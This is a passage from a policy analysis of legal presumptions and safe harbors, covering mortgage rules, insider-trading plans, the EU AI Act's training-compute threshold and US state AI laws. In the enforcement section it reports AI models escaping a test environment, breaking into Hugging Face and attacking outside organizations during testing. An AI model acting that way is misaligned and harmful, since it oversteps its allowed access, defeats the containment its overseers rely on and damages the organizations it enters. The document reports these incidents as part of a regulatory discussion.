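The 43% line separates qualified mortgages from the general standard, so a comparison of the safe harbor with the rebuttable presumption has to use the price line within the qualified category, which is 1.5 points above the benchmark. If Morse's prediction that people move to the edge of a safe harbor is right, there should be an excess of loans priced just under that line.

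The CFPB looked for this in about 60,000 loans from seven lenders and found no sign of it. Loans above the price line also kept a steady share of the market, at less than 4% of purchase loans for ordinary houses. These findings do not necessarily mean that lenders did not care whether they had a safe harbor or only a presumption.

The CFPB's own explanation is that a 2008 Federal Reserve rule already required lenders to check a borrower's ability to repay if the loan was above the same price threshold. These loans therefore carried extra legal risk before 2014. If lenders had adjusted to that risk years earlier, a comparison of 2013 with 2014 would show little change even if they valued the safe harbor highly.

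Small lenders provide a better test. For loans they kept on their own books, the safe harbor extended to 3.5 points above the benchmark, a threshold with no equivalent in the 2008 rule. Bhutta and Ringo found that the number of small lenders' loans dropped sharply at exactly 3.5 points in 2014 but not in 2013. At least some small lenders thus preferred the certainty of a safe harbor to a presumption that already favored them.

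The effect on borrowers is less clear, since a lender can stay under 3.5 points either by charging less or by refusing the loan. Small lenders also made up only 7% of the market, so the result may not apply to large banks with legal departments. DeFusco and colleagues could not examine the question for jumbo loans because only 120 of more than 140,000 were above the price threshold.

They also noted that no borrower had yet sued under the rule, five years after it took effect. Lenders were therefore responding to the possibility of a rebuttal that no court had tested. The CFPB's estimates of the cost of losing a case averaged almost $30,000, or more than $50,000 after an attempted foreclosure. Even a small chance of losing such a case may lead a small bank to treat the edge of a safe harbor as a limit.

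### How the 43% limit ended

The temporary exemption proved more durable than the limit. The CFPB had expected a large market to develop in carefully checked loans above 43% that fell outside the qualified category. Instead, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's share of ordinary purchase loans went from 69% in 2013 to 71% in 2017. They had clearer instructions for calculating income, updated them often, and accepted many borrowers above 43%. Lenders that could use the exemption had little reason to rely on the general standard.

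In December 2020 the CFPB replaced the 43% limit with one based on the loan's price. According to *CFPB Seeks to Delay Mandatory Compliance of General QM Rule* (2021), a notice from the National Association of Home Builders, the CFPB considered price a strong and more flexible indicator of ability to repay. The exemption expired in October 2022.

This was arguably a correction rather than an erosion. The limit had excluded sound borrowers, and among jumbo loans made before the crisis, those above 43% defaulted no more often than those just below it. The weakness of the new trigger is that lenders set the price themselves. If they underestimate risk in a boom, they will charge less for risky loans, and more of those loans will qualify.

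In March 2026, the White House told the CFPB in an executive order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, to consider a broader safe harbor for loans that smaller banks keep on their books. In July the CFPB was still deciding whether to change the definitions, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026).

### Well-timed sales inside a safe harbor

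Executives often own many shares in their company and regularly know things about it that investors do not. US law forbids them to trade on such inside information, but courts have developed the details case by case and the boundaries are uncertain. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10b5-1, which gives executives a defense if they arrange a sale in advance through a trading plan. If they adopt the plan in good faith and without inside information, they can let the sale go ahead even after learning something important.

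The original rule required no waiting period and let executives cancel their plans. Suppose an executive at a drug company arranges to sell 10,000 shares in two months at the market price, which is now $50. She then learns that a drug trial is failing and that the price will drop to $30 when the news comes out. She lets the sale proceed and receives $500,000 instead of $300,000. If she had learned that the trial was succeeding, she could have canceled the sale and kept the shares. An executive who already knew the result when she adopted the plan would have no valid defense, but an outsider would struggle to prove what she knew.

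Jagolinzer's 2009 study found signs of both kinds of timing. According to the summary in Kim, Kim and Rajgopal's *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (2025), share prices tended to fall after sales under these plans and to rise after executives ended a plan early. The evidence on early endings came only from companies that chose to disclose them.

*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample, which covered 20,595 plans and $105.3 billion of sales between January 2016 and May 2020, according to the securities-law blog Cooley PubCo (2021). The paper identified three warning signs of abuse: a short wait before the first sale, a plan for only one sale, and a first sale before the company announced its results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that 38% of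 plans showed the third sign.

Mondaq's *WSJ Raises More Concerns About Potential Insider Trading Under Rule 10b5-1 Plans* points out that the studies could not establish what any executive knew. Some executives might have timed their sales well by luck, or because they judged public information better than investors did. These explanations are less plausible when profits are large and concentrated in plans with very short waits before the first trade.

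An executive could meet every condition an outsider could check and still defeat the rule's purpose, because the safe harbor combined an easily checked fact, the date of the plan, with a condition that was very hard to check, the executive's knowledge on that date. Nobody had weakened the safe harbor's text or granted anyone an exception. Counting violations would have revealed little, because the suspicious sales looked compliant.

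Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023), in *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?*, found that chief executives could get around the rule's intent by canceling plans selectively or managing the company's earnings. Kim and colleagues report that the same study also found sales under plans to be generally less opportunistic than sales outside them. The safe harbor may therefore still have been better than none, and abuse inside a safe harbor does not show that removing it would reduce abuse overall.

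### The cooling-off period

In December 2022 the SEC amended Rule 10b5-1. Executives now have to wait at least 90 days after adopting or changing a trading plan before they trade under it, and until two business days after the company files its report for the quarter in which they adopted or changed the plan. They must also certify that they have no inside information. The SEC banned overlapping plans, limited executives to one single-sale plan a year, and required companies to disclose when a plan begins or ends.

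Kim and colleagues found that the share of plan sales made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. That mostly shows that executives complied with the new 90-day limit. More importantly, share prices fell less after plan sales than they used to, and executives became less likely to sell under a plan shortly before disappointing results. Sales outside plans improved too, but by less, which suggests that the amendment had an effect beyond any general change in the market.

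Plan sales fell only from 52.5% to 50.3% of all insider sales, although critics had warned that executives would sell outside the safe harbor instead. Executives who had previously sold soon after adopting a plan reduced their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than others did. The number of their sales outside plans did not increase much, but they continued to time some of those sales suspiciously well. Share prices still rise after executives end plans early, so disclosure has not removed the benefit of canceling.

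To test whether investors reacted less to plan sales only because they trusted the new rule, Kim and colleagues looked at price movements on the day of the sale, before the public knew that an insider was selling. Those movements also became smaller, so greater trust is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The amendment may not have caused the improvement by itself. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, argue that companies were tightening their own policies in the same years. The SEC's chairman had already urged companies in 2020 to consider waiting periods, and law firms told clients to review their plans before the amendment was final. Prosecutors then charged an executive, Peizer, with adopting plans while he had inside information, which reminded companies that a plan did not guarantee protection. Many companies go further than the law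 requires, for example by banning all trading in the weeks around quarterly results.

Early plan sales nearly disappeared, which is hard to attribute to anything except the 90-day requirement. The decline in well-timed selling could easily have both causes. Kim and colleagues found the largest improvement at companies where executives had often sold soon after adopting a plan, but those companies had the most room to improve under either explanation.

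The amendment worked partly because the SEC made the rule depend less on an executive's state of mind and more on a date that anyone could check. Information goes stale during a 90-day wait, so what the executive knew on the first day matters less. A modest drawback is that share prices at the companies most affected by the amendment seem to have become slightly less efficient at reflecting information, since investors learn about a company from insider sales.

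### Rare decisions by a few companies

These methods need many observations. DeFusco and colleagues could detect missing loans because they had more than 140,000 jumbo loans to examine. Studies of whether AI developers train models just under a compute threshold will usually have far fewer cases. Suppose past patterns suggest that two companies would have ended up just above a new threshold, and none does. If the companies decide independently, chance alone would produce this result about 14% of the time. With five expected cases, the probability falls below 1%, but five cases from one company may reflect a single decision.

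A good comparison group is also harder to find for the largest power plants or AI models. Jumbo loans could be compared with millions of smaller mortgages that differed mainly in size and were exempt from the limit. The few companies that can build the largest plants or models differ from all others in money, staff and technology. They may also influence where the legislature sets the threshold. If a company persuades lawmakers to set it just above its planned project, the project will look like bunching even though the company did not change it.

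Results from cases near a threshold are weak evidence about cases far from it. Lenders' reactions to a 43% debt-to-income limit do not show how they would treat a borrower at 70%, and a developer far above a compute threshold may have no practical way to get below it. Averages can also miss the most important harm. Researchers can detect a 0.2 percentage point change in the default rate across thousands of mortgages, but a rule meant to prevent one disaster in 20 years could succeed or fail without leaving any pattern in the data.

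Internal records are likely to be more informative than counts for such decisions. The FTC's staff memos recorded why officials thought a merger was safe, and a company's planning documents could show whether it had scaled back a project because of a legal threshold. But researchers would need access to those documents, and a company that expected outsiders to read them might not write down its reasons.

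## How training compute has performed as a trigger

Too few companies train models near 10^25 FLOP for economists to study the AI Act's threshold the way they studied the 43% limit on mortgages. But researchers have estimated the training compute of dozens of models, enough to check whether the threshold separates the most advanced ones from the rest. The European Commission has also had enforcement powers since August 2026, and its first cases show which disputes a compute figure can settle.

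### The case for compute

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take, because it has to reserve the chips. It can't run benchmarks until there is a model to test, and it only learns after release how many people use the model. Compute is also a single number that every developer can calculate in the same way.

The threshold also leaves out most small developers. On a 2025 question-and-answer page, the European Commission estimated that reaching it costs tens of millions of euros. Only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk at the time.

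Compute is a rougher guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, tested how closely the two go together. It took models with known training compute, left out one at a time, and estimated the missing figure from the model's benchmark scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Four of the models were:

| Model | True training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmark scores (FLOP) |
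|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The estimates show roughly how much compute other models needed for the same scores. Qwen-2.5 72B was below the AI Act's threshold but performed like a model well above it. An error of this size hardly matters for a model trained with 10^23 or 10^27 FLOP, but near the threshold, compute alone is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable.

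In 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six outside studies on classifying models, including one on training compute thresholds. In the preface to another, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the editors write that a clear scientific consensus "has yet to be established". The Commission therefore had expert advice on the threshold but no agreed measure to replace it.

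### How many models are above the threshold

Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that had probably used less but might not have. It had high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33, mostly because the developers of those nine had published the model's size and the amount of training data. Another 14 estimates were low-precision, and Epoch AI called the remaining ten speculative. It used benchmark scores to estimate that Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro had each used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. With an average error, the true figure for either could be from about 7 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25, so either model might be below the threshold.

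Epoch AI could give no figure for some models. It included GPT-4.1, for example, because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by the time GPT-4.1 was released. This means only the developer can easily check training compute. An outsider who wants to know whether a company should have notified the Commission has to estimate the compute from indirect evidence such as the model's performance.

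The list also differs from a count of models with duties under the Act, because it covers models worldwide, including some that may never reach the EU market, and treats the variants of a base model as one. Regulators will have to decide when a variant becomes a separate model. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) discusses whether OpenAI's Sol needs its own training-data summary if it is based on another model, Luna. The lab plans to treat such models as separate.

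The number of models above the threshold is likely to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast by Kumar and Manning, predicts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Starting from 33 in mid-2025, that would require 20 to 78 new models a year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, which would be at least as fast as the low forecast.

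Growth at 10^26 FLOP is less certain. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model above that level, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. In December 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes later stages of training. A reply points out that the largest Claude models may still be above 10^26. Anyone extrapolating the trend would have expected Anthropic to be among the developers routinely passing that level, though one company's disclosure cannot disprove a forecast about the whole industry.

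### Old models above, efficient models below

Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, each took about 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By the time of the second release, developers had learned to get far more out of the same compute. If the estimates are right, no compute threshold could include the newer model and exclude the older one.

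Most of the errors so far are probably false positives. Inflection-2 (2023) reached the threshold with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and Mistral Large and Aramco's Metabrain were just above it at about 1.1 × 10^25. GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, was the best model when it came out. By the end of 2026, newer models had overtaken every released model on Epoch AI's list, and few if any of the listed models would still match "the most advanced models", as the Act's definition requires.

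These false positives have done little harm so far. According to its website, the European Commission will not apply the Act to general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027. This delay covers nearly all the released models on the list. When it ends, providers that still offer these models, by then several years old, will have to evaluate them, withdraw them, or argue that they no longer belong in the category. If many choose to argue, the Commission may receive its first large group of sound rebuttals at once.

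False negatives are harder to count because researchers look for large models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, given their small size. Yet o4-mini is much better at mathematics and programming than GPT-4, which is above it. Distillation makes such cases more likely, since the Commission lets a developer leave out the compute that went into the parent model. A company could train a parent with 10^26 FLOP, use its answers to train a small model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and release only the small one.

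Whether o4-mini was a false negative under the Act depends on which models it is compared with. It was more capable than many models above the threshold but less capable than o3, which OpenAI released alongside it. Because the Act's definition is relative, it can exclude a small model that is more dangerous than a covered one. This is a weakness of the definition as much as of the compute threshold.

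### Reasoning and later training

Two changes in how developers build models have weakened the link between training compute and capability. The first is reasoning at run time. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, which improves its results on hard problems. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP, while 20,000 tokens of reasoning take 4 × 10^15, or 40 times as much. Because the model does this work after training, none of it counts toward the threshold.

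Epoch AI therefore did not estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their benchmark scores. It included o1 and o3 because each was probably built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o. The Commission has to classify reasoning models too, so it cannot avoid the problem this way.

The other change is the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this as the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The Commission's guidelines count compute from this stage toward the threshold if it contributes to the model's capabilities. But an operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model's programming much more than one spent on reading more text, and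 the threshold counts both equally.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that newer models can advance the frontier of capabilities with much less training compute than some older models used. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most 22% of that. According to the statement quoted on LessWrong, these include models that advanced the frontier more than a year after Grok-3.

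Compute still has some use as a trigger. Among the models a company offers at one time, the largest is usually still the most capable, and Anthropic may have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train its best ones. Anthropic also did not say that any of its leading models was below 10^25. The threshold probably still covers nearly every model at the frontier, along with a growing number that are far behind it. But the margin before it misses a leading model is smaller than the growth in data centers would suggest, and further gains in efficiency would shrink it.

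### Evidence of avoidance

A developer that wants to avoid the systemic-risk duties could shrink its training run, distill a larger model or underestimate its compute. If developers were shrinking their runs, few models should fall just above the threshold. Epoch AI's list shows the opposite. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, six fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But the list dates from before the duties began in August 2025, and developers had planned most of those models long before then, so it can't show how they have behaved since.

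Neither Epoch AI's list nor the press coverage of enforcement identifies a company that sized a training run to stay under 10^25. That is weak evidence that no company did, because neither was an investigation of avoidance. A company that cut a run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 would look the same from outside as one that had always planned the smaller run, so proof would have to come from planning documents or a whistleblower.

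Secrecy is easier to establish. In March 2026 an official told Bertuzzi (2026) that larger providers had been hesitant to share information with the AI Office, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The AI Accountability Lab assessed 39 public summaries of training data and counted 20 as missing. It found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, even though reports had compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the larger American models. The missing summaries show that some providers have not met one of the Act's simplest duties, and a presumption that relies on self-reporting requires more cooperation than that duty does. They don't suggest that providers are hiding compute figures above 10^25, because the summaries are compulsory whatever a model's compute.

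Leading developers have little reason to stay below the threshold, since doing so would mean selling a weaker model. The temptation is greatest for a mid-sized company that plans to use slightly more than 10^25 FLOP and has no safety department. Such a company could use a tenth less compute without making its model much less capable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information and access to models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. But on its AI Act website, the European Commission says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which it expected to continue and perhaps intensify after 2 August. In theory, such repeated private contact makes an authority lenient, but it also helps a small office learn about a technology that the companies understand better.

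The office is small for its task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported just before the enforcement powers took effect that the unit responsible for using them had 36 people. If the forecast for 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, each member will be responsible for three to nine models above the threshold.

When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, it asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler. It must therefore have a working idea of who those providers are. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could provide some of the opposing evidence an authority misses when it talks only to companies.

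By then, AI agents had presented a harder case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organizations during testing. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. The Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

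The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

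The public argument about these cases has been about whether the Act covers incidents during testing, not about compute. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not be reportable.

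A narrow reading would waste the early warning that compute gives, because the duties would not cover the period when a developer's engineers first discover what the model can do. It would also erode the law by narrowing its scope. But a wide reading would subject experiments that never become products to rules that the legislature wrote for the market.

It is much less clear how the presumption itself has fared. The European Commission's account of its enforcement powers mentions notifications and dialogues, but no accepted rebuttal, no designation of a model below the threshold and no public list of the kind Article 52 requires. Any of these may still exist, since a short explanation of the Commission's powers need not mention every decision, and accepted rebuttals can stay confidential. It is therefore too early to conclude that the presumption has held because nobody has rebutted it,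 or that the Commission has privately been generous in accepting rebuttals.

The Commission appears to have given designation a low priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document from early 2026 listed the criteria for designating models among the rules the Commission had put off. The Commission could still designate a model under the criteria already in the Act's annex. But the delay in developing those criteria leaves designation less ready as a remedy for false negatives, just as efficient models make it more useful.

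### Raising, replacing or supplementing the threshold

France and Germany want a different threshold, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. Article 52 already allows rebuttals, so they presumably had a more developed procedure in mind. People who disagree about how strict the Act should be can therefore agree that the threshold is out of date.

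Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the obvious next number, would release too many models. The Commission would be raising it to concentrate on the most advanced models, but the presumption would no longer cover some of them. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would have been outside the presumption a few months after its release, and so would most of the Claude models from 2026.

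A smaller increase would be more accurate but harder to defend in negotiations. Doubling the threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would mean it no longer covered nine of the 25 models, including Inflection-2, Metabrain and Mistral Large, none of which is close to the frontier today. But it would still cover Mistral Large 2, from the same French company as Mistral Large, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A government that wanted to help its developers would therefore have a reason to ask for 2.5 × 10^25, and negotiators could not defend the lower figure as a round number.

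Whether the threshold should rise is uncertain, because the two kinds of technical progress that Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions support opposite changes. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to cover only the leaders. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The second reason carries more weight if the Act should cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

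The alternative is to measure capability directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed this for voluntary pacing, but regulators could use the same measure as a trigger. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning altogether, so it would have one of compute's weaknesses in a worse form.

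A broader set of tests could cover more abilities. Burden and colleagues propose scoring models in four areas, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combining the scores to decide whether a model is general-purpose. They want a method that is clear, hard to manipulate and usable for about two years. They set no thresholds, but show that the choice of threshold and averaging method changes which models qualify. Similar tests for systemic risk would track capability more closely than compute does, but a provider could dispute every such choice.

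Compute therefore seems better suited to deciding who must notify the Commission than to deciding who stays in the category. A low threshold for notification does limited harm, provided that officials can quickly remove weak models from the category and designate strong ones that fall below the threshold. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation, and another of the Joint Research Centre's studies considers how many people a model reaches. These factors would help the Commission identify a small, efficient agent that compute alone would miss. However, they are standards, which the Commission can be slow to apply, as its cloud investigations under the DMA showed.

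Raising the threshold could keep the rule current or weaken it, depending on what replaces the lost coverage. In 2025 the European Commission said the purpose of an update was to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". An increase that released Inflection-2 would serve that purpose if the leading models stayed covered, by individual designation where necessary. Raising the threshold to 10^26 with no designations would weaken the rule, even if the Commission justified it by technical progress, because it would release models that fit the Act's own definition.

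The Commission's August 2026 *Frequently Asked Questions* still described changing the threshold as an option. Leaving it at 10^25 FLOP could weaken the presumption, though it looks like the strict choice. As a growing number of ordinary models cross the threshold, a unit of 36 people will have less time for each notification and each rebuttal. It could then start accepting arguments it has not properly checked, or stop pursuing providers that fail to notify.

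## Presumptions and safe harbors in other AI laws

The AI Act's compute threshold disadvantages companies that cross it, but most other presumptions and safe harbors in AI law favor the company. If a developer follows a recognized framework or publishes its safety documents, the law makes its compliance easier to prove or lawsuits against it harder to win.

### The EU's code of practice and harmonized standards

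A provider of a general-purpose model can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The European Commission calls adherence to the code a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance" in its guidelines. It will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and may count their commitments in their favor when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has to explain its own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter, so xAI has to justify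 its copyright policy in some other way.

The AI Act reserves the legal presumption of compliance for harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, the law presumes that it meets the duties that standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A company that follows only the code of practice gets no such presumption and still has to satisfy the Commission that its measures are adequate. The Commission regards the code as temporary until harmonized standards are ready.

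The code also leaves much open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. Guidance like this can make the code more demanding without changing its text.

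### Systems that providers exempt themselves

The AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a listed system can conclude that it is not high-risk only if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that puts résumés into a uniform format would probably qualify, but software that ranks applicants by predicted performance would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

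A provider can claim this exemption without the Commission's agreement, which it would need to rebut the compute presumption. It only has to document its own assessment and register the system in an EU database before selling it. A national authority can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The exemption therefore requires little paperwork and holds unless an authority checks the assessment.

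That makes the database important, since it shows authorities which providers have exempted themselves. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission sought to reduce the registration burden for these systems, which would save companies some work but could leave authorities with less information. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for most listed uses, so it is too early to know how often providers will exempt themselves, or how often they will do so correctly.

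### Presumptions that help injured people

The EU's revised 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI. An injured person normally has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But a court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must presume causation if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

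Another presumption, which suits AI especially well, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The injured person then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Suppose a patient receives an overdose from an insulin pump controlled by a neural network. The patient can't explain what went wrong inside the network, and perhaps the manufacturer can't either. Once the patient shows that a defect probably caused the overdose, the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. This is a much larger change in countries whose courts usually demand something close to certainty than in those where "more likely than not" was already enough.

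A company can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defense. Under the previous directive, the Court of Justice interpreted that knowledge as the most advanced available, regardless of the industry's usual practice. The defense therefore narrows as research advances, even if industry practice stays the same.

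Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so courts have yet to apply these presumptions.

### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. If the state attorney general sued, the court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had complied with the section of the act that applied to it and any further rules. Each section set specific duties, such as yearly impact assessments for companies that used high-risk systems, but also included the duty of care itself. On a literal reading, a company therefore had to prove that it had taken reasonable care before the court would presume that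 it had.

The presumption would probably have made little difference in court. Colorado's general rule on presumptions resembles the federal one, so a presumption shifts only the burden of production. To rebut it, the attorney general would have had to offer some evidence of carelessness, which would have been necessary even without the presumption.

The act also contained a separate defense, for which the company had to prove two things. First, it had discovered and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. Second, it complied either with both an international standard and the latest risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, or with an equivalent framework. Neither the presumption nor the defense applied to claims under other laws.

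Some industries got much stronger protection. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as fully compliant with the AI law, and this could not be rebutted. Banks got the same treatment, but only if their own regulators' requirements were at least as strict as the AI law's.

None of these provisions took effect. The legislature postponed the act's effective date to 30 June 2026, and xAI challenged the act in court in April. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

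The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so there is no longer a duty that a company could be presumed to have met. Companies must instead tell people when automated tools materially influence an important decision, explain unfavorable results, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Complying with the new act is no defense under any other law. A company generally has 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This grace-period provision expires in 2030.

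The new act also lets the attorney general adopt presumptions about when a tool "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the act applies. The draft rules of October 2026 contain one that would work against companies, which have already lost a presumption in their favor. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for the draft presumption to be narrowed.

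The attorney general has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that the offer does not bind future enforcement and wants it written into the rules. An official's restraint protects a company less than a safe harbor does, for the same reason that Barron and Rakoff distinguish non-enforcement from a waiver.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. Companies can still face discrimination claims under other laws, so they have some reason to follow good practice even without a safe harbor.

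### A Texas defense and California's private certifiers

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through certain means, including outside feedback and adversarial testing. Discovery through an internal review counts only if the company also substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. Following such a framework is therefore not a defense by itself. The act also presumes that everyone has used reasonable care, without requiring them to do anything to earn it.

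As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Organizations that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, so the attorney general could withdraw approval from one that lost its independence from the industry. The attorney general could also do so if new technology made an organization's methods obsolete.

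Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that California enacted SB 813 in 2026. Legislators amended the bill several times, so the 2025 version is a poor guide to what developers now get in return for certification.

### Immunity in return for published documents

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would protect developers from lawsuits over their AI products' errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests and limits, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. It would also have to explain known failures to the professionals. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

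The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its medical assistant miscalculates doses for children. If an error harms a child on 20 March, the developer is still immune unless its conduct was reckless. If it has published nothing by 31 March and an error harms a child on 10 April, it loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the harm. If the doctor never reads updates, the developer could argue that the missing update did not cause the harm.

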